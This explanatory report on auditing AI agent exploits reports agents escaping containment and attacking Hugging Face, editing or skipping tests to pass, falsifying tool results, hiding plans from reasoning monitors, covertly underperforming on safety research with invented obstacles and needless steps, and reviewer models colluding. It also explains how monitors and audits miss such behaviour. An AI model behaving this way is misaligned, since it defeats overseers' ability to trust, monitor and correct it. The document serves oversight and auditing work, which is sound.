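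The monitoring has several layers. *Activation probes* look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript to decide whether a person should intervene. Transcripts don't contain internal activity, so unless OpenAI had saved that activity or could run the deactivated model again, the back-test could only have tested the layers that read text.

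It's also unclear which event counts as the escape. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent reached the internet just after midnight on 7 July, about 100 hours before the first agent obtained internal data from Hugging Face. Lowenstein Sandler puts the escape at around 9 July, which fits the 30-hour figure better. So the result may not mean that the new system would have raised an alert within half an hour of the first internet access.

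A back-test is a reasonable first check, because a monitor that failed it would be hard to defend. But passing it tends to overstate how well the monitor will do on the next incident, because the developers knew what had happened in July when they built the monitor and could choose instructions and thresholds to suit that case. Suppose they try 20 monitors, each with an independent 30 percent chance of catching any given incident. The chance that at least one catches the July incident is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9 percent. The developers keep one that does, but its chance of catching the next incident is still only 30 percent.

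Even if the developers had never seen the July records, one success in one test would give a 95 percent Wilson interval of 21 to 100 percent for the detection rate. A monitor that raises an alert every half hour would also pass this test.

The back-test also assumes that the monitor is switched on. thezvi's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* quotes the journalist Harry Booth as saying that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. If so, part of the problem in July was missing coverage, which a better detector wouldn't have solved. OpenAI now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of its coding tool Codex, and that change may matter more than the half-hour figure.

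People who review an old alert also know what happened next. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know that it happened. The message board that OpenAI's staff found on 27 June looks like an obvious reason to stop the evaluation once we know about the attack, but the person on call had to decide without knowing about it. A back-test shows when the alert would have appeared, but not whether anyone would have acted on it.

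On 20 September, an agent in a closed training environment reached a public chatbot while trying to identify the writer of a blog post. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Mediafax reports that the run still continued for about two and a half hours. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch failed, so the delay may have been partly technical.

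A response at that speed would probably still have been early enough in July. The alert would have taken thirty minutes and stopping the runs two and a half hours, which would have left more than a day before the breach. This assumes that responders recognised the alert as serious and that stopping a large group of agents takes no longer than stopping one run.

When OpenAI searched further after the September incident, it found other cases in which agents had reached outside services. Its monitoring had underrated the severity of some of them. Some reviews had also treated an attempt as a failure because the agent didn't get the information it was looking for, even though its requests had left the closed environment. Judge instructions for the next search should therefore include a question about whether a request left the environment, separate from whether the agent found its answer.

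These missed cases are more useful for testing than the July attack, provided that OpenAI holds them out until it has settled the monitor's design and mixes them with many ordinary runs. Cases that outsiders find are especially useful, because a test set made up only of incidents the developer found itself will favour the kinds of behaviour its tools already detect.

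## Who carries out the audit, with what access, and what must be reported

The router company could investigate its support agent itself or invite outside auditors. An authority with legal powers could also investigate without the company's consent. These investigators can see different records and have different reasons for bias.

### Who can see what

A developer that investigates its own model can follow a behaviour from training to everyday use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks signs of misaligned behaviour throughout reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue or change the training. OpenAI can also compare tests with real use. Its researchers were surprised to find that models which often reasoned about tests and oversight respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. Finding this required data from real use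 as well as test results.

The developer also has the most to lose from a serious finding, which can delay a release or help somebody sue the company. The staff who investigate may have designed the test that went wrong. The router company has the same conflict of interest and less information, since it has its own tickets but doesn't know how the model was trained. It shouldn't give the audit to a manager whose bonus depends on closed tickets.

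Invited outsiders have less at stake in the result, but they see only what the company shows them and may soften their findings so that the company invites them again. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between checking how a developer carried out its own assessment and investigating the same question with independent methods. Only independent investigation is likely to find exploits that the developer missed.

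A company's right to approve a report doesn't always keep bad news out of it. In June 2026, METR (2026) published a test of GPT-5.6 Sol that it had done under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. The published report still says that METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. METR disclosed the approval requirement at the top of the post, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI objected to anything.

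An authority can demand records a company would rather keep private. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request documents from developers of general-purpose models, examine the models itself, and appoint independent experts to help. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

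A state that sues can usually demand internal documents and question staff under oath. But it wants to win, so it has a reason to pick the incidents that look worst. The 80 incidents are allegations until a court has examined them. An authority may also lack the specialists and computing power to read millions of transcripts.

State attorneys general also have leverage over OpenAI through the commitments on safety and security decisions that they secured as part of its restructuring (Not For Private Gain, 2026). Not For Private Gain, a campaign that monitors the restructuring, argues that OpenAI's nonprofit must therefore answer for how the company handled the July incident.

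### OpenAI's embedded assessments

*Embedded assessors* are outside researchers who work inside a company. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give them the access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Until then, outsiders had often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing the finished model isn't enough. A model can cause harm inside the company long before release, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo, which studies whether models work against their developers, says such testing couldn't have prevented incidents like the one at Hugging Face. This is convincing because OpenAI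 never intended to release the model responsible for most of that attack.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether they do so in tests or internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months; agreed models and periods only |
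| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That run only; a broader study of monitoring still needs an agreement on scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, including those for reward hacking | Six weeks from early December |

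METR's assessment is the closest to the kind of audit described here. According to OpenAI's announcement (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*), METR can query versions of the model saved at different stages of training, and read records of training runs and of what the monitors flagged. It can set its own priorities within the selected run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Being able to query the model would let METR repeat suspicious situations with it, which METR couldn't do in July.

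Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms for the auditors' working environment. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI on devices that OpenAI provides. They can read many old transcripts from training and tests, as well as the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also use some of their own tools. OpenAI decides whether to grant more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

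Apollo can talk only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest others. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. This rule could easily discourage an employee who wants to point out a missing set of logs without telling a manager.

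Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects readers from rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence against itself.

Transluce must first take disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that isn't enough, it can also approach the committee directly. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but it isn't an outside authority.

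Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists rules on disclosing conflicts and on "cool off periods", which usually restrict people who move between an auditor and the company it audits.

Goodfire's assessment shows why such rules matter. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. thezvi thinks the assessment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The work may still improve safety, but readers shouldn't consider it as independent as the other audits.

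All four assessors plan to publish something. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can say publicly if the removals affected its conclusions. Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. If it found that OpenAI's tests missed 5 percent of reward hacking by a released model and 40 percent by an internal one, the public would see only the first figure. The board committee will receive the full report, so it would see both figures and could act on them.

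OpenAI has similar rights over Apollo's reports, but can't remove a finding simply because it's unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that the company can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. These grounds are legitimate but broad, and outsiders can't check how OpenAI applies them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential to the agreement.

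OpenAI hasn't kept its promise of employee-like access. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told public radio that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the programme as a retreat. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the July attack.

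OpenAI replies that this kind of work has no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Some evidence for that expectation is that OpenAI and Transluce plan to run a longer assessment in early 2027 with access to more models.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. An assessor in that position can publish a reliable answer to a narrow question, but can't tell readers whether the company chose the right question. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An auditor would need to check this to find out whether staff respond properly to reports of exploits.

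### METR's report on Anthropic

METR has also investigated Anthropic, with deep access to the company. Its report, which came out by mid-November, examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not exploits. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the main result is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase.

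The report shows that outside access can help people check a company against its own rules. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared her colleagues' findings with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety rules. She concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

Redactions can remove evidence that readers need to assess a report's conclusions. METR reported no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. METR warned that the redactions included some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. Readers can use that warning to judge how far to trust the report, but they still lack the redacted evidence about bottlenecks.

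For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR access to their best internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company before publishing a joint one, and could disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved. Readers can use the joint report to assess the industry as a whole, but they can't always tell which company had a particular problem.

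### Should companies have a choice?

Some critics want AI investigators to have powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents. The NTSB can demand records, examine wreckage, and publish its findings without the airline's approval. OpenAI's terms for the July inquiry prevented investigators from extending it beyond 13 July or asking how training had produced the behaviour. With powers like the NTSB's, they could have done both.

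The best argument for powers to compel audits is that companies with serious problems have the strongest reason to refuse them, so voluntary audits are least likely to cover the companies that most need auditing. Under voluntary disclosure, a company that publishes its incidents, as Anthropic did, can also look worse than a rival that doesn't disclose its own.

The other side worries that companies will stop inviting outsiders who demand too much. METR shared this concern in July, and its return visits to OpenAI show that goodwill can get outsiders invited back. If METR had been hostile at the start, the public might have had only OpenAI's account.

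This is a strong argument for patience while access is voluntary, but a weak one against a law, because a company can't refuse an inspection that the law requires. A law could still do damage if every discovered exploit could lead to a fine. A company might then search less thoroughly or keep fewer records, and its staff might say nothing without a lawyer.

Air-accident law is a partial model for AI audits. Manufacturers help the NTSB with technical work, and people who sue for damages can't use the board's report as evidence, although they can still use the underlying facts. A similar law for AI might make investigations of serious incidents compulsory, give some protection to what staff tell the investigators, and leave all other assessments to be done at the company's invitation. It would also have to require companies to keep records, because investigators can't examine transcripts that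 have been deleted.

Even with access, embedded assessors may achieve little if they have too few resources or if their findings don't influence development decisions, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The NTSB has the second weakness too, since it can recommend changes but can't order them.

### What the law requires

Most of the EU AI Act's duties on logs and incidents apply only to *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The router company's support agent wouldn't normally be one. For high-risk systems, the relevant articles are:

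- **Article 12:** the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- **Article 19:** the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- **Article 26:** the organisation that uses the system must monitor it, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell the provider about serious incidents.
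- **Article 72:** the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale.
- **Article 73:** the provider must report serious incidents to the national authority.

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

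Article 12 requires records of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. It doesn't specifically require records of the model's reasoning text or the code that calculates its score, so a company could comply and still lack records that an auditor looking for exploits needs.

Article 73 is more helpful after an incident. The provider must investigate, but it must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This should help prevent the common mistake of repairing the system first and then being unable to replay what happened.

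The duty to report depends on whether the harm amounts to a serious incident, which means death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Suppose a hiring agent is meant to score applicants but copies the scores from an old file instead of reading the applications. If an employee notices before anyone uses the scores, the provider probably has nothing to report. If the old scores disadvantaged women and the employer relied on them, the provider may well have to report a breach of rights, even if nobody can prove a financial loss.

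The most capable general-purpose models come under different rules. Since August 2025, the Act has required their developers to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this, and its deadlines for the first report range from two days for disrupted infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights or property. Serious cybersecurity breaches also count, with a deadline of five days, so an agent's attack on another company could be reportable even if nobody was hurt.

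California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of very large models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours.

Most of these incidents involve actual harm, but a developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. This applies only if the deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

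The false tool results in the July transcripts show how hard this is to apply. The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer, and ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception, so OpenAI might not be able to rely on the exception for tests. It is much less clear whether a few crude falsifications showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A coding agent that secretly edits a test to make its work pass would almost certainly not meet that threshold.

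New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report. Lawmakers amended it to bring it closer to California's law, so, like that law, it probably won't require developers to report most harmless exploits.

| Rules | In effect | Would a developer have to report an exploit that harmed nobody? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | December 2027 or August 2028, with the high-risk rules | No, unless it breached rules that protect fundamental rights |
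| EU code for general-purpose models | Legal duty since August 2025; the code itself is voluntary | Usually not, but a serious cybersecurity breach could count |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Only for deception of the developer that materially raises the risk of catastrophe |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Probably only in similar cases |

A company's own promises can fill part of the gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its public safety framework under both California's law and the EU code, and covers risks including loss of control. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. If a company promises in its framework to investigate every case of monitor evasion, an auditor can check whether it did, even in cases where nobody was harmed.

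Harmless exploits are often the best warning of harmful ones, but reporting every one to a government would make little sense, since a single developer may find thousands of cases where a model edited its tests. Aviation has a confidential system for reporting near misses, separate from accident investigations, and AI companies could share new kinds of exploit in the same way.

### What an audit report should contain

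A reader who can't see the records has to judge an audit by its report. Transluce plans to document its working conditions under AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for outside assessments. A report on exploits also needs to describe the search in enough detail that readers can tell what the search could have missed. The following example uses invented details for the support agent.

| What to state | Example |
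|---|---|
| Who did the audit, who paid, and who approved the team | An outside firm; the router company paid and approved two auditors |
| The question and the definition | How often does a closing note claim a confirmation that no customer gave? |
| What the terms excluded | Refunds, and all tickets before March |
| The records and their gaps | 100,000 runs; transcripts for 99 of 100 tickets sampled from the mail server |
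| Access that somebody refused | The developer didn't provide the model's reasoning text |
| The search and its errors | A judge scored every run; people read 5,000, including 2,000 with low scores |
| Results with their uncertainty | 1,031 confirmed cases; estimated rate 1.1 to 1.6 percent |
| Evidence for and against the stated cause | An extra form entry greatly reduced false notes in replays of one ticket; other tickets not tested |
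| Who commented on drafts, and what changed | The company asked for four changes; the auditors accepted two, both listed |
| Redactions and their effect | Customers' names only; no effect on the conclusions |
| Repairs, notices and dates | New form on 3 September; 900 customers contacted by 10 September |

The report should also include a few complete cases, with the instructions, the agent's actions and the evidence that those actions achieved nothing useful. The auditors should choose some at random, because the most striking cases can make the whole set look worse than it is. Borderline cases also help, because they show readers what the auditors counted as an exploit and let those who disagree recount the results.

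Dates matter because companies often want time to act before publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems first. A delay is reasonable for a weakness that other people could attack, but it doesn't help a customer with a broken router. The auditors can set a deadline in advance, tell affected customers at once, and publish the date on which the company first received each finding.

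## What a review of records cannot show

Suppose the router company repairs its ticket form, and auditors then read 300 of the agent's transcripts, chosen at random, without finding an exploit. This result suggests that exploits are probably rare, but it doesn't show that the problem is gone.

### How much a clean sample proves

If a share p of all runs contains an exploit, the chance that n random runs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the prevalence at which that chance is 5 percent:

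upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 300 runs, the bound is about 1 percent. (The upper Wilson limit is slightly higher, 1.3 percent, because it belongs to a two-sided interval.)

Readers also miss some exploits. If they catch 60 percent, the upper bound rises from 1 percent to about 1.7 percent (1 / 0.6), or up to about 170,000 exploits in ten million runs.

| Random transcripts read, no exploit found | Bound if readers catch every exploit | Bound if they catch 60% | Exploits still possible in ten million runs |
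|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.7% | 170,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.17% | 17,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.017% | 1,700 |

People would have to read 50,000 transcripts to get the last figure down to 1,000. At ten minutes each, that would take one person more than four years of work.

The 60 percent is an estimate. If it comes from a test in which readers caught 30 of 50 known exploits, their true recall could be as low as 46 percent, which would raise the bound for 300 transcripts to 2.2 percent. The estimate also applies only to exploits that readers can recognise. If nobody realises that marking a complaint as spam is an exploit, recall for that exploit is zero, and a clean sample of any size puts no limit on how often it happens.

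The formula also assumes that the runs in the sample are independent draws. This is true if the auditors pick each run at random from the whole ten million, even if exploits come in bursts. But auditors may find it easier to pick ten days at random and read 30 runs from each.

Suppose the agent exploits the form only when the refund tool is down, which happens on 5 days in 100, and that 40 percent of the runs on those days contain an exploit. Then 2 percent of all runs contain one. If readers catch every exploit, they have only a 0.2 percent chance of finding none in 300 runs chosen individually at random. If the 300 runs instead come from ten randomly chosen days, there is a 58 percent chance that the sample includes none of the five bad days and therefore no exploits.

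Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs from each day, and ρ measures how much more alike runs from the same day are than runs from different days. In the example, ρ is about 0.39, so the 300 runs provide only as much information as about 25 independent runs, and the upper bound is over 11 percent instead of 1 percent. An auditor can't estimate ρ from a clean sample, because it contains no exploits whose clustering could be measured, so it's safer to draw runs individually.

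Clustering also limits how well a clean sample can predict later behavior. A reviewer who had read everything the agents in the Hugging Face case did up to 9 July would have found plenty of cheating but no attack on the company. Hundreds of the agents joined such an attack two days later.

A clean result can also be precise but uninformative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research in which Astra worked on a simulated research task. The model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, but in none of 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm false data would do. By the formula, the rate under those prompts is below 0.015 percent. But in 41 to 51 percent of samples across Apollo's tests, depending on how much Astra reasoned, its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Partly for this reason, Apollo doesn't consider the low rates substantial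 evidence about the model's alignment.

### Reasoning text as evidence

If a model writes down its plan, an exploit is easier to recognise. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps. It studied an OpenAI model being trained to write software, with a reward when all tests passed. The model found two shortcuts that worked on almost every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other skipped the tests.

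The researchers could find both shortcuts afterwards with a text search, so they knew which runs contained them. They had GPT-4o, a weaker model, look for cheating both with and without access to the reasoning.

| What GPT-4o read | Recall, ending early | Recall, skipping tests | Recall, both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

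The recall figures cover only two crude and very common shortcuts. The precision figures are probably too low, because they count GPT-4o's detection of any other real exploit as a false alarm. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that there may be many other exploits that neither they nor the monitor noticed.

The researchers then tested whether penalising suspicious reasoning would stop the cheating. They used a less advanced model that could edit its tests, although its instructions prohibited this. They counted a run as cheating if the code passed the tests with the model's edits but failed at least one after they undid those edits. By halfway through ordinary training, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught nearly all the cheating.

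In a second training run, the model had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. It solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than the first model, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. In one example, the model discussed plausible repairs in its reasoning, then changed a test so that it would pass.

An auditor would have had an easier job than this monitor, which couldn't see the edits. But the experiment shows that cheating may continue after retraining has made the suspicious reasoning disappear. The auditor can check for this by restoring the original tests and running them on the model's code, and should also ask whether the developer trained on the reasoning itself. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommends against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning. Baker and colleagues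 warn that weaker pressures, such as penalising long reasoning or repairing only the flaws that the monitor finds, might have a similar effect.

**The position in 2026**

In July 2025, around forty researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere described readable reasoning in AI models as a new and fragile opportunity for safety (TNW, 2026). For some months it looked fairly robust. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a March 2026 test in which models had to follow instructions about how they reasoned, such as avoiding a certain word. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the instructions in only 0.3 percent of cases when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. OpenAI found the result encouraging, since a model with so little control over its reasoning probably can't disguise a plan in it.

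Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had more control over its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. In reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

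Most of the loss occurs because Astra's reasoning is often short and sometimes empty. The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol mostly disappears when Astra reasons at length. A set of health questions was an exception. A controlled change to the questions shifted Astra's answers, but in its reasoning Astra justified them on what looked like independent grounds. An auditor who read any one of these runs would have had little reason to suspect that the change had influenced the answer.

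OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning in training, and it is still investigating why the model's control increased. Outsiders have focused on a change in architecture that, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, lets models think for longer before they write each token. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture doesn't explain the increase in control, but its statement doesn't address why the reasoning is shorter. Some critics worry less about Astra than about its successors. They fear that other companies will take the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all (Fortune, 2026).

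By November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that this model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. He adds that monitors that read both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

**How far to rely on it**

Reasoning text can reveal why an agent acted, which is the best argument for using it. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that their work would have been much harder without the reasoning text. Another argument is that complicated exploits may be impossible without written reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text.

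The argument against relying on models' written reasoning is that they need less of it than they used to. Tests by AISI suggest that, without written reasoning, Astra can do tasks that take humans about ten times as long as the tasks earlier models could do without it. Written reasoning is also least dependable for the behaviour auditors most need it to reveal, such as sandbagging, which may leave no other trace. The newsletter Transformer quotes OpenAI as writing that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

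Auditors should therefore give a stated plan to cheat much more weight than the absence of one. Suppose an auditor thinks a suspicious run is equally likely to be deliberate or accidental, and then finds nothing incriminating in the model's reasoning. If 95 percent of deliberate exploits show up in the reasoning, the chance that the run was deliberate falls from 50 percent to about 5 percent. If only 40 percent do, it falls only to about 38 percent. The auditor would need a recent estimate of this rate for the model being audited, because a figure from 2025 may be badly out of date.

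### Records that the system could change

All these methods assume that the records are accurate. If the system could have changed them, every conclusion drawn from them is weaker, including those about how often exploits happen and why. Examining the same records more closely may not help. METR notes that sufficiently successful tampering might not be detectable from a transcript.

Missing evidence raises the upper bound, just as careless reading does. If half of all exploits were missing from the support agent's transcripts, the bound would rise from 1.7 percent to 3.3 percent. But the auditor couldn't know what share was missing, so there would be no reliable bound.

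As in a completeness test, auditors can look for false or missing entries by comparing the transcripts with a record that the system can't reach, preferably one that another organisation keeps. If 300 refunds chosen at random from the payment provider's books all match the transcripts, the transcripts probably have false or missing entries for at most about 1 percent of refunds.

Reasoning text has no second record of this kind. The payment provider has a record of the agent's €49.90 payment but not of what the agent wrote beforehand. If the system could have changed its stored reasoning, the auditor has to establish its motives another way or leave the question open. The audit report should state which records the system could write to.

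### When every record looks correct

Accurate and complete records can still hide a failure if the company asked for the wrong thing. Suppose the manual tells the support agent to close a ticket once the customer confirms that the router is online. The agent asks customers to restart their routers and look at the light. An overheating router comes back online for a few hours, the customer truthfully confirms this, and the agent closes the ticket.

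If a company's definition of success is flawed, reading another million transcripts won't reveal the flaw, because they will all meet that definition. For example, a phone company's support agent may write a true closing note, follow the manual, and get a good rating from the customer. A judge that works from the manual will approve the run, and the company's records will match the transcript. Complaints may even fall, because customers who have given up don't write again.

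To find the problem, somebody has to measure what customers wanted, which was a router that keeps working. The company could pick 200 closed tickets at random and phone the customers a week later. Suppose 150 answer and 45 of them, or 30 percent, say the router has failed again. Among all 200, the share is between 22.5 percent, if everyone who didn't answer has a working router, and 47.5 percent, if none of them do. Even the lower figure would be alarming, though it's subject to chance because the 200 are a sample.

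The company should also phone customers whose tickets human staff closed under the same rule. If their routers fail as often as those of the agent's customers, the manual is probably at fault and the agent has just followed it. If their routers fail much less often, the agent has been relying on a weakness in the rule that the staff didn't use.

The wording of the question matters. If the caller asked "Did the agent get your router back online?", most customers would say yes, because the question repeats the mistake in the manual. OpenAI's user trial of the GPT-4o update had a similar weakness, because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings used in training. If the company later judged the agent by these phone calls, it would need another measure to check them.

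A case at OpenAI is similar, although the request was clear and the model did less than people asked. In August 2026, researchers noticed that Astra was making poor progress on safety research. It added unnecessary preparatory steps, dropped solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's finding that in most of these sessions the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the company's monitors didn't flag the behaviour. A reviewer who read one of these sessions on its own could easily mistake it for a difficult project that was going badly.

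OpenAI then wrote pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like work on AI capabilities. It used a hidden list of criteria to measure how much Astra completed. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, Astra met 10 percent of the criteria on the safety tasks and 16 percent on the capabilities tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both.

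| Runs included in the comparison | Gap between the two kinds of task |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without runs whose reasoning stated an intention to hold back secretly | 4.7 points |
| Also without runs whose reasoning contained any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

So a monitor that looked only for stated intentions would have missed the runs that produced most of the gap. The last row suggests that ethical doubts contributed to it, but runs with doubts may also have involved harder tasks.

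OpenAI thinks the simplest explanation is too much caution, partly because telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. It found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, though it can't rule out motives that didn't appear in the model's reasoning. In some tests, one of the graders used in Astra's training scored covert underperformance higher than either an open refusal or full effort. OpenAI hasn't shown that this grader caused the behaviour, but if it did, the model had learned to exploit an oversight flaw.

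### When the reviewer resembles the model under review

If two judges each miss 20 percent of exploits and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 4 percent. Similar models tend to make similar mistakes, so the real figure may be much higher. If m is the share that each judge misses and c is the correlation between their misses,

share that both miss = m² + c × m × (1 − m)

With a correlation of 0.5, the two judges together miss 12 percent. With a correlation of 1, they miss 20 percent, because the second judge catches nothing that the first one misses.

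The same problem arises between a judge and the model it reviews. A model that treats a shortcut as normal in its own work may also treat it as normal when reviewing. METR's AI analysts seemed to do this when they adopted the viewpoint of the agents they read about. More worryingly, the reviewer might deliberately protect a copy of itself. METR warned that reading transcripts full of cooperating agents could have made its analysts more likely to collude.

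Resemblance between the monitor and the model it monitors can also distort comparisons between models. In OpenAI's tests of how easy Astra is to monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol monitored both Astra and itself. If a model is better at following reasoning in its own style, this would make Astra seem harder to monitor relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since no monitor can learn anything from empty reasoning.

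Baker and colleagues suggest that a model's reasoning could one day drift so far from ordinary language that only the model itself can understand it. Another copy of the model might then be the best monitor available, but the developer would first have to eliminate the risk that the copy would collude with the model it monitors.

Two judges from different developers may still miss the same exploits, because the developers may train on much of the same text, so the overlap is worth measuring. If each judge misses 20 of 100 known exploits, they should both miss about 4 if their errors are independent. If they both miss 14, the auditor should treat them as little better than one judge and have people read more of the runs that both approved.

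### Disputes over what was forbidden

People may agree on what an agent did but disagree about whether it was allowed. AISI tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent). When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

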